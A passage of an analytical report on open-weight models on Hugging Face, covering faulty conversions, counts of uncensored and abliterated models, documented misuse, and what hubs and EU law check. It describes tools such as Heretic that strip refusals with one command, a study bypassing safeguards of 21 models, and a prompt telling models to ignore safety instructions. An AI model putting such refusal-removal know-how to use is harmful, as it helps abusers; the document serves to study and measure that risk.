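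Kahana and colleagues provide better evidence about language models, because they compared only models with the same base. Their results support relying on popularity to a limited extent. Official releases dominate downloads in these families, and the best official version scored 11 to 18 points higher than the average model on a combined test of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. But it ranked about 30th of 650 in the Qwen2.5-7B family and 62nd of 280 in the Mistral 7B family.

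The most popular model was never the best. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, a rarely downloaded maths fine-tune from NVIDIA solved 96.0% of maths problems, compared with 83.2% for the popular official version. Some of the smaller gains that Kahana and colleagues report, of one or two points, may be luck. They picked the top scorer from hundreds of models on about 500 questions per task, and luck usually accounts for part of the top score in such a comparison.

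Popularity doesn't guarantee that a model runs either. For each of four base models, Kahana and colleagues selected the 300 most popular fine-tunes and 100 random ones. Only 1,208 of the 1,600 downloaded and ran. In the Mistral family, 160 of the 400 failed, including at least 60 of the 300 most popular. Kahana and colleagues mention missing weights and a lack of library support for older models as causes, but do not count them separately.

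They also describe the vast majority of uploads as "low-quality or broken", but they base this on low scores, not on a diagnosis of faults. A model trained to write fiction may score badly at maths without being faulty. They also cut off maths and coding answers at 512 tokens, which could lower the scores of a model that reasons at length.

Likes are too rare to help with most models. *Learning From the Best* started with 967,002 models that were at least six months old and 300 megabytes in size, and 66,909 (6.9%) had two or more likes. Within this group, the correlation between likes and downloads was only 0.36.

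### Documentation, reputation and reported scores

People who use models in their own software say that popularity matters little to them. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 8.3% of users rated likes as critical when choosing a model and 13.9% rated downloads as critical, compared with 40.3% for model size and 37.5% for documentation. Popularity may still influence these users, because Hugging Face lets them sort search results by downloads or likes, and they may never see models further down the list.

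Detailed documentation is a better guide to popularity than to quality. Among the sentiment models, model card completeness correlated at 0.62 with download rank but only at 0.15 to 0.23 with performance on easy examples. In *Learning From the Best*, the most downloaded models had cards with a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for less popular ones. A program using features such as card length, file count and model size could rank a popular model above an unpopular one about 86% of the time without testing any answers. Good documentation helps people use a model correctly, but a publisher can copy it. The malicious repository's card was almost identical to that of the OpenAI model it imitated.

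Only 12.5% of the users in the survey rated a well-known organization as critical. No study seems to have compared publishers' reputations with how often their files are faulty. The official releases did well in Kahana and colleagues' test, which is partial evidence in favour of established developers. But Microsoft, Unsloth and bartowski have all had to correct or replace files. Well-known publishers may be useful more because they fix faulty files than because they release none, since they have many users who notice problems and staff or volunteers who respond.

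Benchmark results, which 26.4% of users rated as critical, apply to the files and settings that were tested, so a high leaderboard rank for an original model doesn't show that a redistributor's conversion works. Results on a publisher's own page may also be hard to reproduce. Kadasi and colleagues found that about 88% of the sentiment models with usable reported scores did worse when retested. Because the retest often used different data, this doesn't establish their conclusion that the publishers overstated performance. For example, a publisher can honestly report a high score on film reviews for a model that was trained on them and scores lower on tweets.

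### What user comments reveal

Comments can contain more specific information than any count. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, classified 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face. The table shows some of the topics, and one thread can belong to several.

| Topic | Threads |
| --- | --- |
| Requests for access to a restricted model | 85 |
| Calling the model from code | 61 |
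| Installing it on a computer or server | 60 |
| Quality of the output | 53 |
| Requests for a permanent identifier for citations | 47 |
| Abnormal output, such as garbled or empty answers | 22 |
| Bug reports | 14 |

At most 36 threads, or 5.4%, were about abnormal output or bugs. This figure is not an estimate of how many models are faulty, because nearly all 38 models were official releases and many comments on such pages come from people who haven't yet managed to download or start the model.

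Phr00t/Qwen-Image-Edit-Rapid-AIO, an image-editing model and one of the few community derivatives in the sample, received an unusual number of complaints, with 31 threads about the quality of its output. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that users are particularly sensitive to quality. Another possible reason is that a distorted face is easier to notice than slightly worse text.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a model works, because most models get little discussion. Only 60 of the 1,280 popular models that Liu and colleagues began with had at least 50 discussion threads. Typical derivatives have far fewer users than these models. If one download in 1,000 led to a report, a faulty model with 200 downloads would have an 82% chance of receiving no reports. Most models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads.

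A complaint is most useful when other people can repeat the test. Roughly half of the 12 benchmark threads were about difficulty reproducing published scores. In one, a user measured 66.64 instead of the expected 68.4 and named the testing program. With those details, others can check whether the model or the test set-up caused the difference, which they couldn't do if the user had only said that the model "feels worse".

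### Why faults go unreported

Ajibode and colleagues asked users what they do when a model's documentation is incomplete. Some search other sites or ask the community, and others run small tests or switch to another model. One user said they first look for the missing details elsewhere and, if the model is still unclear, either run small experiments or switch "to a better-documented alternative". Another said they would avoid using the model for anything like production. These answers are about missing information rather than faults, but a user who finds a fault has the same options.

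Switching to another model often takes only a few minutes, because there are so many similar ones. Writing a useful fault report takes longer, since it should include the software version, the settings, the exact prompt and preferably the parent model's answer. Most of the benefit goes to other people. The user must also decide whether to contact the model's maker, the redistributor or the application's developers, and may get no reply.

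Users notice problems. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents named performance that doesn't match a publisher's claims as one of their three main concerns, making it the most common choice among the risks. The survey did not measure how often users report such problems. It covered developers who publish code on GitHub, and they can probably investigate a fault more easily than someone who only chats with a local model.

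Many users may blame themselves or their software, but no survey seems to have measured this. It is easy to suspect the wrong party. The Ollama user who received a 159-byte template at first wondered whether redistributors had made a mistake, and theliphant suspected another program when a Qwen model began stopping at random. Both described their problems in public. People who blame their own prompts are less likely to do so, so public comments can't show how often users blame themselves.

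Users who cannot compare a model with its parent may not realize that it has a fault to report. Most models on Hugging Face have no parent listed, and even a listed parent may be too large to run on the user's computer. Someone who gets poor code from a 4-bit file may conclude that small models are bad at programming, then delete the file and try another model.

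## What faulty models do to estimates of misuse

A file that a user deletes after a few bad answers stays on the hub, and surveys go on counting it. People often treat the number of uncensored models on Hugging Face as a sign of how much harm to expect from them. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, gives a count of more than 6,000 abliterated models alongside anecdotes about pornography, scams and a planned attack. Getting from such a count to real harm takes six premises:

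1. Hubs hold many repositories labelled uncensored.
2. These repositories contain different models.
3. The models work.
4. They answer requests that their parent models refuse.
5. People use them.
6. Some of that use does harm.

The total amount of harmful use can be written as a sum over distinct models:

H = Σ uᵢ · wᵢ · hᵢ

Here uᵢ is the number of requests people send to model i, wᵢ is the share it answers competently and without refusing, and hᵢ is the share of those answers that contribute to harm. A count of repositories gives at best the number of terms in this sum, and copies inflate the count.

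### Why the counts differ

The largest count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected every repository from 15 prolific publishers. This produced 17,727 candidates for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company then used GPT-5 to filter out 30.3% as false hits, which left 12,360.

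| Kind of repository | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 | 28.1% |
| Compressed repackagings | 8,164 | 66.1% |
| Merges | 547 | 4.4% |
| Harmful training datasets | 178 | 1.4% |

GPT-5 labelled each repository once, and no human checked a sample. The precision of the labels (the share of the 12,360 that were correctly included) and the recall of the search (the share of all uncensored models that it found) are therefore unknown.

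Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had earlier arrived at 11,598 models by a different method:

1. They collected 17,104 text-generating models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for 15 words such as "uncensored" and "NSFW".
2. They built a graph that links each model to the models and datasets from which, according to its metadata, its maker derived it.
3. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored on the basis of their descriptions and tags, and labelled 171 datasets in a similar way.
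4. They trained a neural network to classify each item in the graph from its own description and those of its neighbours.
5. They applied the network to all the models.

This method can find a model whose page never mentions refusals but names a toxic dataset used in its training. In cross-validation, the network reproduced 98.9% of the model labels, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. But the labels came from what publishers had written, so the test doesn't measure how often the network is right about a model's behaviour.

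Lin and colleagues also define "uncensored" broadly, as any model without safeguards, including base models that nobody trained to refuse. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral's base model Mistral-7B-v0.1. Seven of the top ten are general-purpose releases from Mistral or EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. These seven received 72.6 million downloads, about 40% of the list's total. Anyone estimating how many people use models with their refusals removed would have to exclude these seven.

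The press counts are lower. WYSU reports over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models were tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. Heretic is a program that removes refusals automatically.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including plain base models, to July 2025 |
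| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Uncensored models, their copies and related datasets, January 2024 to March 2026 |
| WYSU | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models listed in 2026 |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three tags, July 2026 |

A broad search followed by a classifier can find some uploads that a tag count misses because their publishers didn't add the tag. The tag count also covers only what is online on one day, whereas 10a Labs counted 936 repackagings from an account that has since disappeared from the site. The gap is wider than the table shows because the counts have different dates. 10a Labs found roughly 900 to 1,100 new uploads a month in early 2026. If that rate continued, its method would have found about 16,000 repositories by July, well over twice the tag count.

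The two press figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. One covers only abliterated models and the other covers three labels, yet they differ by only about 500. Many models may have several of the labels, or the two counts may come from different kinds of search. Neither article explains its counting method.

The highest of these counts is about 0.4% of the 3,192,960 models that Hugging Face's *Models* page listed in late October 2026.

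### Copies of the same model

Most uncensored repositories are copies. Three redistributors made 52% of the repackagings that 10a Labs found: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). Each original has 2.4 repackagings on average. Other accounts repackaged huihui-ai's 192 originals about 1,800 times, or about nine times each, which leaves an average of about 1.9 for the other originals.

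Compressed models make up an even larger share of the list by Lin and colleagues, at 8,647 of 11,598. Removing them leaves 2,951, close to the 3,471 originals in the later study. The similarity is partly coincidental because one list includes plain base models and the other covers eight more months of rapid growth.

Copies also spread between hubs. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Adding up the counts from several hubs would count these models more than once.

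Even 3,471 probably overstates the number of different models, because 10a Labs counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights. If a maker publishes an adapter and also a complete model with the adapter merged in, the two can count as separate originals. Many originals are also close substitutes for each other. The 12 Gemma 4 12B derivatives that Abliterlitics tested could count as 12 originals, although a user who wants an uncensored Gemma needs only one that works.

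Heretic has made near-substitutes very easy to produce, since it can remove a model's refusals with a single command. According to 10a Labs, publishers released about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. One account, MuXodious, used it on models from 72 families in 79 days. This growth shows how easy it has become to publish an uncensored model, but it is weak evidence that more people want to use one.

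Copies still matter for risk, because they keep a model available if its maker's upload disappears. They also limit the effect of faulty conversions. If the original is sound and each of k conversions works with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a model has three conversions and each independently has an 80% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99.2%. A bad conversion therefore rarely makes a model unavailable. But all the copies can inherit a fault in the original. If huihui-ai publishes a model that still refuses requests or has an outdated template, about nine other repositories may have the same problem.

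### A worked correction

The table shows how the largest count shrinks when limited to original models that work as labelled. The last step uses Hurtado's result that 57 of 71 checkpoints were uncensored.

| Step | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| All repositories found by 10a Labs | 12,360 |
| Remove training datasets | 12,182 |
| Remove repackagings | 4,018 |
| Remove merges | 3,471 |
| Keep 57 in 71 | About 2,800 |

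The result is 23% of the starting figure. Removing copies accounts for nearly all of the reduction, at 8,164 repositories, while allowing for models that still refuse removes fewer than 700. Removing merges is debatable, since a merge can be a new model. Keeping them would give a final figure of about 3,200.

The last step is only an illustration. The 71 checkpoints were not a random sample. Hurtado took them from a list that covered Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma but had no separate Mistral family, although Mistral models account for 15% of the Western-origin repositories with a known base model in 10a Labs' count. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the share that works would run from 70% to 88%, or from about 2,400 to 3,050 models.

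It is unclear whether the true share is higher or lower than 57 in 71. Hurtado could classify only checkpoints that loaded and produced answers, so the ratio leaves out any uploads that don't run, which would have lowered it. But some of the 14 that seemed to refuse may have been misclassified, which would make the true share higher. "Works as labelled" is also a matter of degree, as the Gemma derivatives showed.

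Lin and colleagues also ran some models, which gives a second check on whether uncensored uploads work. In their introduction, they describe a random sample of 84 uncensored models, all of which they confirmed to be uncensored. But according to their detailed account, they sampled only 48 models, 12 for each of four production methods, and then added the models from which these were made. The other 36 therefore seem to be parent models that also lacked safeguards.

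Researchers asked 84 uncensored and 22 censored models 55 harmful questions each. The uncensored models answered 69.3% of the questions without using a refusal phrase, compared with 23.1% for the censored models. GPT-4o rated the uncensored models' responses an average of 4.24 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, so most of these models can't have been writing nonsense.

The results for compressed models are the most relevant to redistributed copies. The 12 compressed models answered 68.1% of the questions without a refusal phrase, compared with 71.9% for their parents, so compression seems to have little effect on how often a model refuses. This test is weaker evidence about damage, because it counts nonsense as an answer if it contains no refusal phrase. The average harmfulness scores, 4.39 for the compressed models and 4.47 for their parents, are better evidence that most of the compressed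 models worked, although a single broken model could go unnoticed in an average over 12.

### Who uses the models, and for what

Some uncensored models are popular. In late October 2026, Hugging Face showed 1.73 million downloads for a Qwen3.8-27B derivative with both "Heretic" and "Uncensored" in its name, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's official release. Hugging Face counts each GGUF file in the derivative's repository separately, so the number of people who downloaded it is probably much lower.

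Most uncensored models are not popular. The models listed by Lin and colleagues averaged 15,461 downloads, but fewer than 8% had more than 10,000. A few very popular models raise the average.

Applications are better evidence of use, because somebody has chosen a model and written software around it. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub projects that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before Heretic caused a jump in the number of models. 10a Labs links this growth to Ollama, which makes models easy to install and is mentioned in 43% of the projects' README files. The supply of models and their use in applications therefore grew at different times, apparently for different reasons.

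A GitHub project can also have no users. The 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, and a star only means that someone bookmarked the project.

10a Labs classed 411 of the projects (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. These labels also lack a human check, and even a fairly accurate classifier could produce a misleading share. If π is the true share of malicious projects, s the proportion of malicious projects that the classifier recognizes, and c the proportion of other projects that it correctly leaves alone, then the share it reports is

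sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

If s and c were both 90%, a reported share of 25% would correspond to a true share of about 19%, or 308 projects. Nobody has measured s and c for this classifier, so the error could be larger or smaller, and in either direction.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower share when two security professionals read the projects themselves. They judged 14 (6%) of 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models to be designed for malicious services. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, and most of the others had harmless purposes. The two studies cover different periods and use different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove that GPT-5 flagged too many projects.

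In both studies, "malicious" covers more than crime. 10a Labs also counts content that deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. It found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 malicious projects are something else. Lin and colleagues mention "hundreds of malicious applications" in their abstract, but their table lists 57 (43 websites and 14 GitHub projects). Of the websites, 37 offer sexual role-play and 10 offer help with hacking or malicious code, with some offering both.

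Publishers' own descriptions of their models are consistent with this. Lin and colleagues searched the metadata for words describing each model's purpose and found sexual role-play for 3,446 models (30%) and offensive cybersecurity for 413 (4%). Someone worried about fraud or hacking should therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same total than someone worried about sexual content.

### Why faulty models may hardly reduce the risk

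Someone who wants to do harm needs only one working model. If half of all uncensored uploads were useless, that person would lose a little time on a bad file and then download another, probably one that many people recommend.

Usage data support this argument. According to 10a Labs, 499 of the 1,643 GitHub applications (30%) use Dolphin, a family of uncensored models. Dolphin is popular mainly because it is in Ollama's registry, where users can install it with one command. Developers also try a model before they build on it, and usually drop one that writes nonsense. The models in applications have therefore passed a test that most uploads never had.

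Some users never handle a model file. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of Dolphin from its creator and reports that this version refuses only 2.2% of requests. Paying customers get a model that the company has set up, so faulty conversions by hobbyists don't affect them.

Capable people can also make their own uncensored models. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could bypass the safety protections of all 21 open-weight models they tested. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic removed the safety restrictions from GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and that the model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Staff at an AI laboratory know more than most hobbyists, but WYSU reports that Heretic needs only two lines of instructions and can finish in minutes.

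Most models already have public versions with their refusals removed. Young found such versions for nine of the ten base models in his study. He justified releasing his own by saying that comparable models were already available, but was careful not to claim that they worked equally well.

This argument is persuasive about what a determined and competent person can obtain, but it also undermines the use of repository counts as evidence of danger. It implies that thousands of obscure models hardly matter, whether or not they work. Someone who accepts it therefore can't cite the rise from 600 to 6,000 abliterated models as a tenfold increase in risk.

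The argument is weaker for people with little skill or patience. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering finished models to everyone. A missing template might well stop someone who can only use finished models. No one appears to have measured how many people give up for this reason.

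Because use is concentrated in a few files, faults in those files also matter more. If the Dolphin models in Ollama's registry had a template like the 159-byte one a user found for Gemma 4, the fault could affect hundreds of applications. Testing the most widely used files would reveal more about current risk than another count of repositories.

### How faults can hide what a model can do

Faults can also make a model look safer than it is. If a tester runs a model with the wrong template and gets poor answers, they may conclude that the model is no use to a criminal. Somebody who later runs the same weights with the right template will get better answers.

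The outdated template in huihui-ai's Gemma model may have hidden part of the effect that Fafuła was measuring. Fafuła warns that researchers who don't check the exact prompts can "silently measure the template, not the intervention". The warning also applies to tests of dangerous abilities, which the study did not cover.

The error can be very large in tests that require a model to use tools, as many tests of hacking ability do. If a task needs n tool calls in a row and the software can read each one with probability p, the chance that it can read all of them is pⁿ, assuming that failures are independent and the model can't retry.

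| Share of tool calls that the software can read | All 5 calls succeed | All 20 calls succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 18% | 0.02% | Practically never |

The last row corresponds to Kimi K2 before vLLM's developers repaired its tool calling. A hacking test of that version would probably have shown almost no ability. Repairing the template and parser would then have changed the result completely without changing the model's weights.

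Compression can have a similar effect. Testers with limited hardware may choose a 3-bit file, while someone with a better computer can run the same model at full precision. The loss Kurt measured in school maths at 3 bits could be larger on a long task where every step has to be right.

Whether testers overestimate or underestimate misuse also depends on how they score the answers, because some methods count a damaged model's nonsense as compliance and others count it as refusal. A judge that rates how harmful each answer is would make such a model look safe.

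Testers can check that a model is working properly before the dangerous test by running a harmless benchmark on which its score is known, using the same file, template and software. For a hacking test, the benchmark should also involve tools. If the model does much worse than expected on the benchmark, a low score on the dangerous task is not evidence that the model is safe.

Counts of repositories can also be too low. Publishers may remove refusals without saying so, or host the models on sites that a survey doesn't cover. 10a Labs did not search ModelScope, the Chinese code-hosting site Gitee or private repositories. GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per search, so 10a Labs also expects it missed many applications outside the English-speaking world.

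### Documented cases of misuse

One of the best-documented cases is CopyCop, a Russian influence network that publishes invented news stories. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, identifies two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b that the network is likely using to write articles. According to the report, the network runs these models itself.

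OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, covers the same case and puts the number of websites at over 300. It presents the use of Llama 3 models as a fact, while Recorded Future called the use of the two versions likely. The database summary is AI-generated. Including both the company's report and the database entry in an incident count would count the same case twice.

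Lin and colleagues report that Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, offered two Dolphin models under new names. Both were GGUF conversions by a redistributor, QuantFactory, so third-party copies do reach paying customers. Journalists had reported that the service hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. Muah.AI prohibits such prompts and had begun to remove them, but Lin and colleagues found that some users were disguising new ones.

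The models in both cases are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they were not new when investigators reported on them. These users did not need the newest and largest uncensored models, which get the most press attention.

Evidence from criminal forums is more limited. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one. These listings show interest, but not that anyone used the applications to commit a crime. The search also relied on model names, so it would have missed sellers who did not name the model they used.

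WYSU reports several anecdotes. Accounts on X said they made pornography with abliterated models, and someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a person who wanted to make scam calls. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. These are people's own statements, and none of them identifies the model file. WYSU also notes that better evidence is scarce because the models run on users' own computers, where the developers can't see the requests.

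Some of those computers are visible from outside because their owners have left them open to the internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day search with the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 such machines running Ollama, nearly half of them set up to let a model use tools. About 23,000 of the machines accounted for most of the activity.

TechInformed reports that at least 201 of the machines, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard "uncensored" prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safety instructions. This is a lower bound because the researchers could see only some machines' prompts, and a machine can run an abliterated model without such a prompt. People who leave a server open by accident may also differ from those who have something to hide.

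### What better evidence would look like

Incident reports would be more useful if investigators identified the exact model file and explained how they had done so. Other researchers could then test whether the file works and whether it gave the offender anything that an ordinary model would have refused. If investigators report only that somebody used "an uncensored AI", readers can't tell whether removing refusals made any difference.

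Scans of open servers could record which models the servers run as well as which prompts they use. Companies that host models or sell applications have better data, because they can see how many requests each model receives. They could publish these totals without revealing what any user wrote.

Researchers could also test a random sample of models, with each model's chance of selection proportional to its number of users or requests. The share of selected models that work would then estimate the share of use that reaches a working model. If the true share were around 80%, a sample of 100 draws would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and popular models drawn several times would need testing only once. Download counts are poor weights because publishers can inflate them, so data from applications would be better.

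Testers should run each model in the sample twice, first as an ordinary user gets it, with whatever template and settings come with the file, and then with a corrected template and the most precise version of the weights they can find. The first result would show what a casual user can do with the model, and the second what a skilled user can do. The difference would directly measure how much protection faulty uploads provide.

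## What model hubs check, and whether they should check more

A hub is well placed to find faulty uploads because publishers have to send it every file. Hugging Face scans those files for malware but doesn't test whether a model works. The table lists Hugging Face's main measures for public models.

| Measure | Who acts | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware scan | Hugging Face, after every change | Harmful code in any file |
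| Content policy | Hugging Face, mostly after a report | What a model is for and what it produces |
| Audience flag | The publisher | A warning that visitors can click away |
| Gating | The publisher | Who may download the files |
| Metadata | The publisher, if they wish | Parent, licence, languages |
| "Not working" report | Any user | A public complaint about the repository |

Files need scanning because some formats can run code as soon as a program loads them, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site warns visitors if it finds an unsafe file and advises the owner to remove it. Cisco, which works with Hugging Face on the ClamAV scanner, says that scanning common model formats takes milliseconds. However, JFrog, whose scanner Hugging Face also uses, warns in its guide *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that some models marked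 "dangerous" are harmless and that some malicious ones are not marked.

Users can report a repository for an ethical or legal issue or because it is "not working", according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Each report opens a public discussion. Hugging Face promises that its moderators will review reported comments, but makes no such promise for models reported as not working.

The audience flag is a tag, "not-for-all-audiences", on the model card. Visitors to a flagged repository see a pop-up, which they can dismiss with one click or turn off permanently. Hugging Face staff sometimes ask a publisher to add the tag, as the employee no-mad did in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, points out in *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines* that the pop-up is a disclosure and doesn't verify who is visiting.

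Lin and colleagues found the flag on 16.52% of their uncensored models, or about 1,916. They found sexual role-play in the descriptions of 3,446 models, so at least 44% of those had no flag. A hacking model doesn't necessarily need the flag, because Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes it as a way to spare visitors violent and sexual content they didn't ask for.

### How Hugging Face enforces its content policy

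According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and it requires publishers to reduce the risk of some kinds of misuse before uploading. But Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face does not restrict uncensored models in advance and steps in only after users complain.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher, Audnai, advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that many other models suited to cyberattacks were still online. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of that article, gives examples. Audnai still had other "unrestricted" models on the site, including a GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account, dealignai, claimed to have successfully tested its own GLM-5.3 derivative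 on writing keyloggers and ransomware.

The policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, so dealignai's description looks like an admission of a violation. Hugging Face may not have received a report about it. If hubs remove models because of what publishers admit on the model cards, publishers can keep the model and delete the admission, which leaves users with less information.

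Removing a model from one site often leaves copies elsewhere. The redistributor Triangle104 and all its models have disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not establish who removed them or why, but notes that copies of uncensored models persist in other accounts and registries. Civitai, a hub for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people after it changed its policy in May 2025. Some of them reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies of an open-weight model.

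### What Nvidia's purchase changes

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The purchase has not changed what the hub checks, because it isn't complete. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the deal still needed regulators' approval. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and work with any company's chips. He also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he announced no new content rules or tests.

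The change of owner matters more if the hub starts to grade models. Nvidia describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so it would be judging its competitors' uploads alongside its own. Even a simple test of whether a model runs could favour Nvidia if the hub used only Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use the hub to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Publishing tests that anyone can repeat, and running them on several makers' hardware, would reduce that risk.

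### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and none of the four duties requires a model without such risk to work well.

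Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too, but only for the modification. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this should happen when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens, so a full fine-tune of a model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need more than 12 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand stories might use 10 million tokens.

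If the modifier can't find out how much computing power the original used, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations for models without systemic risk. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the threshold is then

10²³ / (3 · 6 · 27 · 10⁹) ≈ 206 billion tokens

Merging, quantization and abliteration use little or no training, so they fall far below either threshold.

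The guidelines also treat the developer who uploads a model to a repository, rather than the company that hosts the repository, as the model's provider. The Digital Services Act separately requires hosts to offer a way to report illegal content and to act on valid reports, but it imposes no general obligation to monitor what they store. The reporting rules don't cover a model with a bad chat template, because it isn't illegal content.

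Sexual images of real people are an exception to this light treatment. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes an EU ban on AI systems that produce such images without consent, including systems without reasonable safeguards. As of July, when they wrote, the ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, but the Council still had to adopt it formally. It targets the developers and users of these systems. Its wording could matter for the small applications that run on Hugging Face's servers, because Bouchaud and Semenzin found output checks in the code of only 3% of those they audited.

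### Safe to open is not the same as working

In November 2026, a security researcher known as Root0ne published a scan of all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face, through a project called Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files and that five of these were malicious. People had downloaded the malicious models 2,428 times. Hugging Face disabled them, but one copy was still available on Ollama.

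An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models under the label "uncensored". Each file contained an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last tensor, in a part of the file that software for running models does not read. A model can therefore load and answer normally despite the added program. A GGUF header lists the location and size of every tensor, so a scanner can find the extra data without running the model by checking whether the file continues well past the end of the last tensor.

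Five in 226,310 is about 0.002%. In Patodiya's test of the Ollama registry, 2.3% of files did not work, a rate about a thousand times as high. If that rate also applied to GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, about 5,200 of them would be useless. The comparison is rough, because the two hubs hold different files and a scan finds only the malware it can recognize. But it shows that a clean malware scan is little evidence that a model works. Even one malicious file justifies immediate removal, because a stolen password can do lasting damage, but a warning is usually enough for a useless file, which mostly wastes time.

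### Testing whether a model loads

The simplest additional duty for hubs would be to load each model and ask it for a short answer. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that installing one model takes at least 10 minutes. The table applies this estimate to the 1,145,805 Hugging Face models from 2025, assuming their downloads follow the site's general pattern.

| Models tested | Number | Machine-hours | Machines running all year |
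| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,145,805 | 191,000 | 22 |
| Those that reach 200 downloads | 165,000 | 27,500 | 3 |
| The most popular 1.5% | 17,200 | 2,900 | Less than 1 |

If a machine-hour cost $2, testing everything would cost about $380,000 a year. The real figure would be higher, since the largest models need many graphics cards at once and some uploads would need a second attempt. Even so, Hugging Face could probably afford to test every model that reaches 200 downloads. Hubs with less money could start with their most popular models.

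A load test would catch some fraud as well as missing files. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports on fake models that mined cryptocurrency for an attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. The hub would have to isolate the test machines, because a test that follows a publisher's instructions may run malware. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found in May included a Python file that downloaded a password-stealing program.

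The main error would be marking working models as broken. A hub that installed only the documented packages, as Li and colleagues did at first, would have made this mistake with about 19% of popular models. Publishers of unusual designs would suffer most, since standard software is least likely to support those designs. Before displaying a warning, the hub could use repair agents to try to get the model running, which cost Li and colleagues only a few cents per model.

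A check can also err by passing a broken model, which harms users. A load test misses almost every silent failure, so a "works" badge would encourage people to trust a model whose arithmetic is ruined. "Loaded with Transformers 5.7 on 3 December" would be a more accurate label, and the date matters because later versions of the software can break the model.

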